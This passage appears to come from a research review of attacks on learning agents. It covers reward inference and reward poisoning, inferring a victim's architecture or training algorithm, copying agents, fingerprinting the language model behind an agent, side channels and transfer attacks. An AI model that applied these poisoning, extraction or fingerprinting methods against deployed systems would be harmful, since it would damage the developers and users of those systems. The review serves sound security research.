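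| Noisy comparisons between stretches of behaviour | Rewards for impossible transitions |

In the comparisons in the last row, a person sees two examples of behaviour and picks the better one. This is a common way to train a reward from human judgement. An attacker who obtained records of these comparisons could in principle learn more about the reward than by watching the finished agent. The person's mistakes help the attacker if people err more often when two examples are close in value, because the error rate then shows how large the difference is, whereas perfect comparisons would show only the order. This inference relies on mistakes following a particular formula, and Skalse and colleagues doubt that real data will match such assumptions exactly.

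### What an approximate reward is good for

The ambiguity mostly does no harm when an attacker wants to predict the victim in the same environment. Any reward with the same optimal actions as the victim's is good enough, and Skalse and colleagues find that most of the data sources they study are informative enough to find one. A surrogate trained on a shaped reward would also rank actions correctly, because shaping lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount. But an attacker who has recorded the victim's states and actions could train an imitation directly, without estimating a reward. As Cao and colleagues point out, the main reason to want the reward is to predict what the victim would do under different conditions, and the ambiguity matters for those predictions.

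Suppose roadworks divert the robot's warehouse road so that it leads to the customer, and taking that road still gives no reward. A retrained robot would take the direct road, for a reward of 5. An attacker who had recorded the shaped reward as one number per state and action would wrongly predict the warehouse road, because their record would still give it 9. That 9 was the discounted potential of arriving at the warehouse, which the road no longer reaches. An attacker who had kept the full formula, including its dependence on the next state, would have recalculated the road's shaped reward as 0.

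The full formula is not always enough for an attacker. Skalse and colleagues prove that when an action has different consequences in a new environment, a reward can fit all the old data and still imply any average payoff for that action there. The result covers anything an observer could calculate from the victim's exact Q-values, including its policy. It requires that the reward be allowed to vary with the next state.

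Scale matters when the attacker wants to change rewards by a particular amount. The warehouse road earns 9 and the direct road 5, so the attacker must reduce the warehouse road's reward by more than 4 to make the direct road the better choice. The shaped reward gives the same figure. But if the attacker's estimate is half the true size, it will calculate a difference of 2, and a penalty of 2.5, which looks large enough, will fail.

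### A victim that is still learning

The 2017 attack begins when the victim has barely started training, so the victim's behaviour reveals almost nothing about its reward. The Pong agent first chose every action at random, as it would have under any reward function. Its later choices mixed deliberate randomness with partly learned values, whereas the identifiability proofs assume either an optimal agent or one with regular noise. Inverse reinforcement learning therefore cannot supply the reward when the attacker needs it. The attacker would have to find another agent already trained on the same reward, or wait and attack late in training.

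An attacker could learn about a hidden reward from changes in the victim's behaviour, even when the behaviour itself is uninformative. If the victim starts to favour an action after trying it, the result was probably better than the victim had estimated. Estimating the reward from such a change would require a model of how the victim learns, including its learning rule, exploration and starting values.

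For several reinforcement learning algorithms, a learner whose reward is shaped by a potential function makes the same updates throughout training as one with the original reward and initial Q-values raised by that potential (Wiewiora, 2011). Even a complete record of those updates would not distinguish the two, so an attacker who doesn't know the victim's initial Q-values cannot tell which reward it uses just by watching it learn.

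### Poisoning when the attacker knows the environment

An attacker that can change the victim's rewards may not need to identify the learning rule. The usual theory of reward poisoning instead assumes that the victim is an efficient, or "no-regret", learner. Regret is the total reward a learner loses by not following the best policy from the start, and a no-regret learner's average regret per step approaches zero as training continues.

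*Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* (Rakhsha, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes a white-box attack on no-regret learners. The attacker chooses a target policy, leaves the rewards for its actions unchanged, and lowers the reward for every other action until the target policy is the best one available. A no-regret learner will then follow the target policy on all but a shrinking fraction of steps. Since the attacker changes the reward only when the learner deviates from that policy, the average change per step also approaches zero, and a more efficient learner requires less change overall.

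The smallest penalty that works for an action is the amount by which its value exceeds that of the target action, plus a safety margin. For the delivery robot, this is 4, as before. To calculate it, an attacker must know the true rewards and the environment's transitions, but not the learning algorithm.

Knowing how the victim is learning can still make an attack much faster. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, compare a fixed change to the rewards with one that adapts to the victim's learning as it happens. Under mild conditions, the number of steps needed to install the target policy grows polynomially with the number of states for the adaptive attack and exponentially for the fixed one. They also prove that no attack works if the limit on how much the attacker can change each reward is low enough.

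Limits on the range of rewards can also protect the learner. For unbounded rewards, *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2022) presents an attack whose total manipulation grows roughly with the square root of the training time. With bounded rewards, changing the rewards alone is not enough in general, even for a white-box attacker. Suppose that rewards must lie between 0 and 1 and that the target action already earns 0. The attacker can lower the rewards for the alternatives only to 0, which leaves a tie. It could instead raise the target action's reward, but it would have to do so every time the learner chose that action.

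*When Can You Poison Rewards?* turns this into a test for individual environments. It covers linear Markov decision processes, in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of features. An optimisation problem determines whether some altered reward can make the target policy strictly best without changing what the target actions earn. If so, the amount of tampering needed becomes negligible relative to the length of training. Otherwise, any successful attack requires tampering that grows in proportion to the length of training, even against a standard learner with no defences. For a given target policy, an environment can therefore be safe from attacks that use little tampering, even if the attacker knows everything about the environment.

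### Poisoning when the attacker knows neither

Rakhsha and colleagues then assume that the attacker knows neither the environment nor the learning algorithm. The attacker still sees every state, action and reward, and it faces a sequence of learners that train one after another in the same environment. While the early learners train, it replaces their rewards with 0 or 1 with equal probability. These rewards favor no action, and Rakhsha and colleagues prove that the learners then try every action in every state often enough for the attacker to estimate the true rewards and transitions. The attacker then targets the remaining learners with penalties that work in every environment consistent with its data.

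With suitable settings, the cost comes close to that of the white-box attack. The proof assumes a finite number of states, all of which the learner visits with some probability under any policy. It also assumes that each learner makes few serious mistakes relative to the length of its training and has a good chance of finding a near-optimal policy. The cost is averaged over all the learners, so the high cost of exploration matters less when there are many of them. An attacker would not have that advantage against a company training a single agent.

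*Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* avoids the exploration phase. When actions are discrete, its attacker subtracts a fixed penalty, Δ, whenever the victim departs from the target policy. The proof assumes the victim learns efficiently enough that, with probability at least 1 − p, it takes the wrong action on at most a fraction δ of its steps. The expected total change to the rewards over T steps is then at most (δ + p)TΔ. If δ is 0.05, p is 0.01 and Δ is 3, this bound is 18,000 over 100,000 steps, compared with 300,000 for changing every reward by 3. For fixed δ and p, the bound grows in proportion to T, which is a weaker guarantee than that of Rakhsha and colleagues' white-box attack, where the average change per step shrinks.

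The attacker can subtract the penalty Δ without knowing the reward function. But the guarantee applies only if Δ is large enough to make the target policy optimal, which depends on the reward function. In the delivery example, a penalty of 3 would fail and a penalty of 5 would succeed. An attacker who doesn't know this can experiment or choose a very large penalty, which is more likely to be detected. The attacker therefore still needs some information about the victim, but only the rough scale of the reward, which is much easier to guess than the full function.

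An attacker who only wants the victim to perform badly may need to know whether good policies make episodes longer or shorter. In *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Zeng and Singh analyse an attack that adds the same amount to the reward at randomly chosen steps. In a balancing task, good policies keep the episode going, so extra reward makes them look even better and the attack backfires. The attacker has to subtract reward instead, and add it only in tasks where good policies finish quickly. The analysis assumes that the learner always finds the best policy under the altered rewards and spends little time on bad actions.

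### Hiding the environment from the victim

In *Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Lu, Lai and Xu (2025) consider a victim that knows the attacker's strategy. Such a victim might be able to reverse a fixed distortion of its environment, so their attacker chooses the distortion at random before training begins. In their example, one side sends drones to test whether the other has strong air defences. The defender tosses a coin to decide whether to show defences during the test, regardless of what it really has, so the side sending the drones learns nothing even if it knows about the coin.

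The theorem gives a lower bound on the victim's expected regret, R ≥ εPₑ, where Pₑ is the probability that the best possible guess about the true environment is wrong, and ε is a minimum loss from using any policy other than the best one for that environment. With two equally likely environments and no useful information, Pₑ is one half, so the victim loses at least ε/2 on average whatever it does. In a three-state example, the calculated loss was about 44% of the value the victim could have achieved without the attack.

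Lu and colleagues' theorem assumes a finite list of possible environments with known prior probabilities, each with a different optimal policy. It also assumes that the victim learns a model of the environment and plans with it, although they test other learners in simulation. The attacker's cost depends on which distortions it uses and how often, and must stay within a budget. One version of the attack randomly relabels the states that the victim sees. For this version, the attacker doesn't need to know the transition probabilities, but it must control the victim's observations throughout training. The guarantee applies to a victim that fixes its policy before it meets the true environment, and doesn't cover one that continues to learn from undistorted experience.

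### From small environments to deep networks

Most of these proofs concern environments with finitely many states or a known linear structure. Sun and colleagues observe that most poisoning attacks with guarantees assume an attacker who knows the learner's model and the environment, which is possible in a small environment but hard in a large one. A game played from pixels has too many states for a learner to visit each one repeatedly, as the coin-flip attack requires. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* applies its test to deep reinforcement learning by fitting a linear approximation to the environment, but the guarantee covers only the approximation.

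The two attacks designed for deep networks have a different weakness. Their bounds hold if the learner is efficient, and nobody can generally prove this about a deep network in a complicated environment. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that state-of-the-art algorithms do not always find the optimal policy, and they use experiments to show that their attacks work anyway. The bounds also cover the size or number of the changes but not the probability of detection. A developer who monitors rewards might notice a few large changes sooner than many small ones.

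The theory offers little help with the 2017 attack, because its attacker could not change the score and so could not use any of the reward-poisoning strategies. Xu and colleagues note that earlier work on altering a deep network's observations during training, including Behzadan and Munir's, had no theoretical analysis. The poisoning theorems show that an attacker can succeed without knowing the architecture or the refresh period, but only if the attacker controls the rewards.

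## Experiments that infer architecture and training algorithm

An attacker who can alter observations but not rewards usually builds a surrogate model of the victim, and must choose its architecture and how to train it. Researchers have tested several sources of evidence for these choices: the type of input the victim receives, its answers to queries, its actions, and physical traces of its computation.

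### Guessing from the type of input

Behzadan and Munir's 2017 rule, that images suggest a convolutional network and speech a recurrent one, gives the attacker a prior, meaning starting probabilities for different architectures before any probing. Many engineers now use one design, the transformer, for images, speech and text. A transformer treats its input as a sequence of pieces, which are parts of words for text and small square patches for images. OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper is a transformer, although the rule would have suggested a recurrent network. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) tested browser agents built on 14 models, and all the agents read screenshots of web pages with language models that accept images.

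Many robots now run on vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output motor commands. Developers often start from a public vision-language model, called the backbone, and train it further on recordings of robots. According to *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (2026), the backbone of OpenVLA combines the language model Llama 2 with two public image encoders, while SmolVLA uses SmolVLM-2 and π₀ uses Google's PaliGemma. *VLM4VLA* (2026) lists the PaliGemma, Qwen-VL and Kosmos-2 models as common backbones for open robot models. PaliGemma was still in use in November 2026, when *Asynchronous Reasoning and Control for Efficient Robot Manipulation* (2026) described a new policy trained from it.

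An attacker can therefore infer less about the family of network from the type of input, since a transformer is likely whatever the input is. But guessing the exact design has become easier, at least for robots that follow written instructions, because the attacker can start from a short list of named models. A correct guess is also more useful than it was in 2017. An attacker who correctly guesses that the backbone is PaliGemma knows the number and size of its layers and can download the parameters that the developer started from. Further training will have changed those parameters, and policies such as π₀ add a separate network for generating movements, which the attacker would still have to guess.

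An attacker cannot reliably choose the right model from the short list by assuming that developers use the newest one. *GigaBrain-0.7* (2026) compared PaliGemma2, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 on real robots and chose PaliGemma2, the oldest of the three, because it was the only one that ever folded a shirt. Other developers build robot policies on models that generate video. These also take camera images as input, so an attacker could not tell from the input alone which approach a developer had taken.

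### Inferring a network's design from its answers

*Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks* (Oh et al., 2017) showed that an attacker can infer many details of a network by querying it. The paper used a metamodel, a classifier that takes another network's answers as input and predicts how that network was built.

To train the metamodel, the researchers first trained 10,000 networks to recognise handwritten digits, varying the number of layers, the activation function, the optimiser, the training data and other attributes. They dropped the networks that were less than 98% accurate and combined some of the others into ensembles. They showed the same 100 images to 5,000 of these networks and trained the metamodel to predict 12 attributes from their answers. To infer a victim network's attributes, an attacker sends it the same 100 images and feeds its answers to the metamodel.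 Each digit network took only about five minutes to train, but the whole collection took 40 days of computing on a single graphics processor.

The method works much better when the victim returns probabilities than when it returns only its best answer:

| What the victim returns for each image | Average accuracy over 12 attributes |
|---|---|
| A probability for every digit | 73.4% |
| All ten digits in order of likelihood | 69.7% |
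| Only the least likely digit | 54.4% |
| Only the most likely digit | 39.5% |
| (Random guessing) | 34.9% |

Good digit classifiers nearly always agree on the most likely digit, so their top prediction contains little information about the network that produced it. They disagree much more about which digit is least likely.

The 39.5% figure is the most relevant to someone watching an agent, because an observer sees only the action that a DQN rates highest, which corresponds to a classifier's most likely digit. This comparison may be too pessimistic, though, because an agent's actions could reveal more about it than a classifier's labels do. Two good Pong players may move their paddles differently and still win, whereas two good digit classifiers will both label a clear 7 as a 7.

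Some attributes were much easier to infer than others. Given full output probabilities, the metamodel detected dropout (randomly switching off units during training) and max-pooling (a way of shrinking an image between layers) about 95% of the time, against 50% by chance. It identified the number of convolutional layers 67.1% of the time, against 33.3% by chance, but was little better than chance at recognising an ensemble. Among training settings, it identified the optimiser 71.8% of the time and the batch size 50.4% of the time, against 33.3% by chance for both. None of the 12 attributes concerned the timing of updates.

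Oh and colleagues also designed query images to expose these attributes, which raised the average accuracy to 80.1%. A single designed image was enough to detect max-pooling 94.8% of the time, even when the victim returned only its best answer. But these images don't look like digits, so a victim's owner could notice them more easily. An attacker who can only watch an agent could not use them.

The metamodel generalized fairly well to victims unlike those it was trained on. After training on networks with two or three layers of each type, it kept 77% of its advantage over chance on networks with four, or 81% with designed images. But every network in the collection had the same basic convolutional structure, so the metamodel was inferring details within a family that the attacker had already guessed.

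### What knowing the family gained the attacker

Oh and colleagues then tested whether this knowledge made attacks more effective. They used 19 public classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The classifiers came from five convolutional families, such as ResNet and VGG. With 100 queries, a metamodel identified the right family 90.4% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The attacker could always train on other classifiers from the victim's family, which makes the task easier than recognising a new design.

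The researchers altered photographs to make a victim misclassify them, giving the attacker different amounts of knowledge:

| What the attacker knew | Networks used to craft the alterations | Photographs misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Not the family | One from each family | 82.2% |
| The family, as predicted by the metamodel | Others in the predicted family | 85.7% |
| The family, with certainty | Others in the true family | 86.2% |
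| The exact network | The victim itself | 100% |

The classifiers got about 31% of the unaltered photographs wrong. The metamodel's prediction of the family helped an attacker almost as much as being told the family, but neither helped much. An attacker who had the victim itself did 17.8 percentage points better than one who didn't know its family, and knowing the family closed only 4 points of that gap.

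The average also hides large differences between families. Knowing the family raised the error rate from 75% to 87% for ResNets and from 80% to 90% for DenseNets. For SqueezeNets it lowered the rate from 70% to 64%, perhaps because that family had only two members, leaving the attacker one network to work with. These figures come from 100 photographs, so small differences may be due to chance.

Choosing the wrong family weakened the attack much more. Alterations crafted on VGG networks caused errors on 96% of photographs when the victim was another VGG network, but only 52% when it was a DenseNet. Alterations crafted on one network from each family caused errors on 80% when the victim was a DenseNet. An attacker who is unsure of the architecture can therefore do quite well by crafting alterations on several likely ones.

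### When the victim's training data are unknown

Oh and colleagues assumed that the attacker had the victim's training data. Li, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *DREAM*, found that accuracy depended heavily on this assumption. They trained a metamodel on networks that had learned from cartoons. It was right about 80% of the time when the victim had also learned from cartoons, but only about 40% of the time, against 39.8% for chance, when the victim had learned from photographs or sketches of the same kinds of objects.

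DREAM requires the victim's output probabilities and the list of categories it can recognise, but not its training data. The attacker collects images of those categories in several styles and trains thousands of networks on each style. One part of DREAM converts the networks' outputs into a set of features, and other parts, called discriminators, use these features to predict which style a network was trained on. DREAM adjusts the features until the discriminators can no longer predict the style. The features should then contain little information about the training data but still contain information about the network's design, which a metamodel can extract.

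When DREAM was trained on two of the three styles and tested on victims in the third, its average accuracy was between 48.7% and 52.4%, compared with 43.3% to 47.5% for the older method with the same training networks. DREAM also worked on image transformers, with an accuracy of 47.2% against 27.9% by chance, though it had trained on other transformers.

These gains are modest. DREAM predicted the number of convolutional layers correctly 39% to 41% of the time, against 33.3% by chance. If its errors on the nine attributes it predicted were independent, it would have got all nine right for only about one sketch network in 500, so an attacker would almost always have a partly wrong design.

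A partly wrong guess at the victim's architecture may still help with model extraction, which means training a copy that does the same job as the victim. Li and colleagues extracted a digit classifier that was 86.4% accurate. Copies reached 68.5% accuracy with the victim's architecture, 62.8% with the one DREAM inferred, and 45.9% with a random one, so the inferred architecture provided about three-quarters of the benefit of knowing the real one. A random architecture is a weak comparison, because a real attacker would probably choose a standard design known to work well on digits. The experiment doesn't show whether DREAM would beat that.

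### Identifying the training algorithm from actions

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit*, studied how to copy trained agents rather than classifiers. The attacker can run the victim agent in its normal environment and watch its states and actions, but doesn't know the agent's architecture, parameters or training algorithm and can't see the probabilities it assigns to actions. The attacker first identifies the training algorithm, then uses it to train a copy.

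The researchers considered five families of algorithm: DQN, PPO, A2C, ACER and ACKTR. The last four train one network to choose actions and another to judge them. For each family, the researchers trained 50 agents to balance a pole on a moving cart (Cart-Pole) and another 50 to play Pong, keeping only agents that performed well. They recorded 50 sequences of 200 actions from each agent and trained a recurrent network to identify the algorithm from the actions alone.

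In Cart-Pole, the classifier was right 82.4% of the time on average, compared with 20% by chance. It recognised PPO agents 99% of the time and DQN agents 95% of the time, but ACER agents only 54% of the time. Accuracy was higher in Pong, reaching 100% for DQN. Chen and colleagues suggest that DQN stands out because it is the only one of the five that chooses actions purely by their estimated values. A simpler explanation may be that a trained DQN always takes the action with the highest estimated value, while the other agents choose partly at random.

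This result supports an unstated assumption of the 2017 attack, that the attacker knows the victim is a DQN, but only for a victim that has finished training. The classifier learned from successful agents, whereas the 2017 victim began by choosing actions at random. Identifying a DQN also does not reveal how often its target network refreshes.

The 82.4% figure may be too high because the researchers randomly assigned 80% of sequences to training and 20% to testing, without keeping each agent's sequences together. An agent with a sequence in the test set would typically have contributed about 40 others to the training set. The classifier could therefore have done well partly by recognising individual agents, which would not help against a new victim.

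Another experiment tested the classifier on new victims trained with a different learning rate or for twice as long. The classifier identified their algorithm between 78.4% and 80% of the time. It had not seen these agents before, so at most a few points of its original accuracy seem to have come from recognising individual agents. Results for single algorithm families varied more. Accuracy for ACER rose from 54% to 71% with longer training, while accuracy for A2C fell from 82% to 71%.

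Changing the architecture had a larger effect. The original agents used the default networks from OpenAI Baselines, a public software library, which have two hidden layers of 64 units, or one layer for a DQN. When the victims had an extra layer, average accuracy fell to 71.6%, and accuracy for PPO fell from 99% to 65%. An attacker who is wrong about the architecture is therefore more likely to be wrong about the algorithm too. DQN was an exception, at 96%, so the classifier apparently did not identify DQNs by their smaller network.

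### How the algorithm helps to copy an agent

Chen and colleagues used generative adversarial imitation learning to copy the victim. One network learns to distinguish the victim's behaviour from the copy's, and the copy trains until that network can no longer do so reliably. Training the copy requires a reinforcement learning algorithm, which is why the attacker wants to know which one the victim used.

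In Cart-Pole, copies often earned as much reward as the victim when they used the same algorithm, but rarely otherwise. For example, one PPO agent never reached the reward of the ACER agent it imitated. The classifier also misidentified ACER agents most often, so an attacker would frequently try to copy them with the wrong algorithm.

When the attacker used the right algorithm to imitate a PPO agent, the copy gave nearly the same action probabilities as the victim in 97% of states. An agent trained from scratch with that algorithm behaved quite differently from the victim. Knowing the algorithm therefore helped with imitation, but was not enough by itself to predict what the victim would do.

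The researchers also tested whether copies help with observation attacks in Pong. Alterations crafted on a copy fooled the victim more often than those crafted on agents from other families. Unlike those agents, the copy shared the victim's algorithm and had also learned from its behaviour, so the result shows that extraction helps an attack, but not how much of the help comes from identifying the algorithm.

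### Why repeated readings add less than they seem to

Chen and colleagues suggest running the victim several times and taking the most common prediction. Suppose each reading is right 82.4% of the time, the errors are spread evenly over the other four families (4.4% each), and all five families are equally likely to begin with. If two independent readings name the same family, the probability that they are right is:

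0.824² / (0.824² + 4 × 0.044²) ≈ 0.989

Both readings are right 67.9% of the time, and both indicate the same wrong family only 0.8% of the time. Agreement therefore raises the attacker's confidence from 82.4% to about 98.9%. The readings disagree in the other 31% of cases, so the attacker has to keep watching.

Two readings from the same agent are not independent, because the same parameters produced both. If an ACER agent plays like a typical PPO agent in one episode, it will probably do so in every episode. In the extreme case, the classifier would always be right about 82.4% of agents and always wrong about the rest, so every pair of readings would agree and the attacker would learn nothing from the second. The probability that two agreeing readings are correct must therefore lie between 82.4% and 98.9%. Chen and colleagues do not report how often readings of the same agent agreed.

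### Identifying the language model behind an agent

Many agents now consist of a language model and a harness, the software that gives the model its instructions and tools and carries out its actions. Since a few companies supply most of the models, an attacker can try to identify which model an agent uses instead of inferring the model's attributes one at a time.

*Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these methods by what the observer can do. In active fingerprinting, the observer sends queries to the model and reads the answers; in passive fingerprinting, it doesn't control the queries. An observer is also blind if it sees only the effects of the agent's actions, as when watching a robot or a game player.

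Lugoloobi and colleagues studied websites that passively record an agent's clicks, scrolling, key presses and timing. In *CAPTA* (Yan, Huang and Duan, 2026), an online service asks the agent multiple-choice questions that have no right answer, presented as a check that visitors must pass. When asked to pick a colour of the rainbow 20 times, two models always chose red and two others always chose blue. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes how customers can check that a provider is supplying the model they paid for. They watch how a coding agent handles test tasks on their own computer. *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents* (White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) uses ordinary conversation. Pasquini and colleagues used decoy services to identify the models behind attacking agents.

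| Study | What the observer sees | Candidate models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lugoloobi and colleagues | Actions and timing on a website | 14 | F1 score of 0.73 to 0.79 |
| Yan and colleagues | Answers to 10 questions | 25 | 99.0% correct |
| Wang and colleagues | Every step of a coding task | 24 | 91.4% to 98.9% correct |
| White and colleagues | A few turns of conversation | A known set | 98% correct |
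| Pasquini and colleagues | Requests and text sent to a decoy | 15 | About 90% correct |

The F1 score combines the share of a model's sessions that the classifier finds with the share of its identifications of that model that are correct. A perfect score is 1. The website had the least control over the agent and the least accurate results. Its average score rose from 0.27 after 10 recorded events to 0.56 after 50 and 0.72 after 100.

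The harness matters as much as the model in some of these studies. When Lugoloobi and colleagues trained a classifier on agents using one harness and tested it on the same six models using another, its score fell to between 0.10 and 0.21, where chance is about 0.17. Training on both harnesses brought the score back to between 0.74 and 0.81. The classifier also did badly on a website it had not trained on, but this would not matter to a site owner who wants to recognise only its own visitors.

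The accuracy of Yan and colleagues' questions depended less on the harness. They used the same reference answers for seven models in four real agents and identified the model correctly 94.1% of the time with 10 answers and 99.7% with 30. Their worst result was for Claude Sonnet 5 in OpenClaw, a harness that adds a warning about untrusted content. With 10 answers they identified it 67.1% of the time, perhaps because the warning changed many of its answers at once. Their calculation treats the answers as independent because it multiplies their separate probabilities, as the worked example above does.

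White and colleagues' results also suggest that pieces of evidence from a single agent overlap. They tried to tell whether two conversations came from the same agent, without knowing what the agent was. Given one matching and one non-matching pair, their method scored the matching pair higher 77% of the time. Combining 50 conversations from each agent raised this to 94%, but 50 independent pieces of evidence of that strength should have made the distinction almost perfect.

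Asking a model what it is rarely reveals its exact name. Yan and colleagues asked 25 models 10 times each, and only 8% of the answers gave the exact name. Every answer from DeepSeek-V4-Flash described it as an OpenAI model. Pasquini and colleagues had more success by making the model's name a required field in a connection request, possibly because some harnesses tell the model which name to use. When they instructed agents to give false names, the agents' writing still helped to identify them.

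All of these methods are less reliable when the true model may be missing from the list of candidates. Yan and colleagues treated 5 of their 25 models as unknown and, using 30 questions, correctly rejected them 89.9% of the time, while still identifying 94.7% of the known ones. The accuracy of Wang and colleagues' method fell to about 80% when they included unfamiliar models. Yan and colleagues estimate that adding a model to the list costs between $4.50 and $17, far less than training thousands of networks for a metamodel.

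Correctly identifying the model can tell an attacker more than a list of its attributes would. If the model's parameters are public, the attacker can download a white-box copy, unless the agent's developer has trained the model further. If the parameters are private, the attacker still doesn't know the architecture, but can usually pay to practise on the same model instead of a surrogate. Lugoloobi and colleagues argue that attackers who identify a model could choose methods already known to work against it. Neither they nor Yan and colleagues tested whether this makes attacks more successful, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

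### Side channels

A side channel is an unintended trace of a computation, such as the time it takes or the power it uses. Larger layers require more arithmetic and move more data, so these traces can reveal the number and size of a network's layers. Chen and colleagues cite attacks that used timing, power consumption and activity inside a shared processor against ordinary neural networks. Li and colleagues mention other attacks that read data from an unencrypted connection inside the computer.

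These attacks can work even if the victim outputs no probabilities, a serious obstacle for a metamodel. But the attacker usually needs physical access to the hardware or a program running on the same machine. Someone who buys a robot could have that access, but someone who interacts with an agent only through a website normally would not.

Network traffic is a side channel that requires no access to the hardware. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) reports an F1 score of 0.82 for identifying which agent application a person was using from traffic patterns. The method does not identify the language model inside the application, and it often confused general-purpose agents that exchange only plain text.

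In Lugoloobi and colleagues' study of websites, the classifier also relied mainly on timing: how long an agent paused between actions and how much the pauses varied. Random delays made it much less accurate, but after the researchers retrained it on delayed sessions, it recovered most of its accuracy by giving more weight to where the agent clicked and which keys it pressed.

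## Experiments that take knowledge away from attackers of trained agents

Inferring a victim's architecture or training algorithm is worthwhile only if knowing it makes an attack more damaging. Researchers have tested whether it does by running observation attacks on agents that have finished training. They give the attacker less and less information and measure how much damage it can still do.

### Surrogates trained in the victim's environment

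Huang, Papernot and colleagues ran the earliest of these tests in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017). They trained agents on four Atari games using DQN, TRPO and A3C, the last two of which learn a policy directly. Their attacker used FGSM, the gradient method that alters the whole image. With DQNs, a tiny change to the image usually leaves the highest-valued action the same, so the gradient is zero. The researchers therefore converted the action values into probabilities, which do shift slightly, and used the gradient of those.

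With the victim's parameters, the attacker often cut the score by half or more while changing each pixel by at most 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. Ordinary images have 256 shades, about 0.004 apart, so saving the frame as an image erases a change this small. The attacker would therefore have to alter the numbers inside the agent's own software.

The researchers then removed knowledge in two steps. The first attacker knew the architecture, the algorithm and its settings, and could use the training environment, but had to train its own agent from a different random start. The second attacker also didn't know the algorithm or its settings, so it trained its agent with a different algorithm. The attack did less damage at each step, but the second attacker still lowered scores significantly in most games, especially with larger changes to the pixels. When it made large changes to a few pixels instead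 of small changes to all of them, it usually did nearly as well as an attacker with the victim's own network.

Neither step tested a wrong guess about the architecture, because all the agents had the same one. The overall result is also a poor guide to any particular pair of algorithms. *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers* (2020) reports how often adversarial states found for one policy also worked on policies trained with other algorithms. For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, 98% of the states found for a PPO policy worked on an A2C policy, but only 13% of those found for the A2C policy worked on the PPO policy. An attacker who guesses the wrong algorithm might therefore find that nearly all of its adversarial states still work or that few do, and may not know which until it tries the attack.

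He and colleagues provide more recent figures for nine attacks on Breakout. Their black-box attacker practises in the unattacked game and crafts its alterations on a substitute policy. Their proposed attack uses a transformer to choose each alteration, taking into account earlier states, actions and alterations. It favours alterations that, in its training data, reduced the victim's reward over time the most. The table gives the victim's average score under four of the nine attacks.

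| Attack | DQN, white-box | DQN, substitute | PPO, white-box | PPO, substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 355.8 | 355.8 | 426.6 | 426.6 |
| FGSM | 34.3 | 118.3 | 40.6 | 130.3 |
| S-T (attacks only at critical moments) | 57.7 | 68.3 | 44.4 | 69.2 |
| AdvRL-GAN (trains a generator of alterations) | 32.4 | 40.6 | 38.2 | 48.2 |
| Temporal attack | 6.6 | 28.3 | 6.9 | 20.2 |

All nine attacks did less damage with a substitute for the victim's network, but how much less varied widely. The DQN's score rose from 34 to 118 under FGSM, but by only about 11 points under S-T. In this game, the temporal attack did more damage with a substitute than FGSM did with the victim's own parameters.

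### Why attacks transfer

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2019), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, explain these partial losses with a short derivation. They studied classifiers, but the argument applies to any network that an attacker fools by following a gradient. For small changes, the error that an attack adds to the victim is roughly:

added error ≈ ε × ‖g‖ × cos θ

Here ε is the length of the change (the square root of the sum of its squared components), ‖g‖ is the length of the victim's gradient, and θ is the angle between the victim's gradient and the surrogate's. A white-box attacker follows the victim's gradient, so cos θ is 1. If the surrogate's gradient has a cosine of 0.5 with the victim's, the attack adds half as much error as the white-box attack.

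Even a poor surrogate can be far better than none. The four frames that an Atari agent sees contain 28,224 numbers, and in a space with that many dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of only about 0.006 (1/√28,224) with the victim's gradient. A surrogate whose gradient has a cosine of 0.1 with the victim's would therefore add about 17 times as much error as random noise of the same length.

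Demontis and colleagues tested the formula on classifiers that distinguish handwritten eights from nines. Across pairs of models, the cosine correlated at 0.91 with the share of white-box success that a surrogate achieved. Attacks built on simpler surrogates generally transferred better, and surrogates trained on a fifth of the data did about as well as those trained on all of it.

The size of the victim's gradient matters whichever surrogate the attacker uses, which could help explain the lopsided results for Hopper. The angle between two policies' gradients at a given input is the same whichever policy is the victim, but one policy may react much more strongly to a small change in that input.

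### Does matching the architecture help against real services?

In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) tested transfer attacks against the commercial image-recognition services of Google, Amazon, Alibaba and Baidu. They combined different surrogates, training methods and attack methods in 180 ways, and used each combination to alter the same 200 photographs. With surrogates from the ResNet family, Alibaba's service misclassified an average of 6% of the altered photographs of objects, Amazon's 7%, Baidu's 19% and Google's 23%.

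None of the three surrogate families tested (ResNet, VGG and Inception) was consistently best. Differences between the services explained about 65% of the variation in success, and the attack method explained another 24%. The depth of a ResNet surrogate explained almost none, although VGG-16 did about 8 percentage points better than shallower and deeper VGG models. Simpler surrogates were not reliably better, contrary to what Demontis and colleagues found.

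The services don't publish their architectures, so this experiment can't show how much an exact match would have helped. It does show that an attacker has no safe default choice of architecture. Oh and colleagues, who did know which architecture families their target models belonged to, found only a small average gain from matching them. The evidence from image classifiers therefore suggests architecture is one of the less valuable facts for an attacker to infer.

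It is harder for an attacker to cause a particular mistake. The services gave the same wrong label as the surrogate for only 3% to 10% of the photographs. This suggests that attacks like policy induction, which need the victim to choose one specific action, may also be harder, although a game with three actions has far fewer possible wrong outcomes than a service with thousands of labels.

### Recordings in place of the victim

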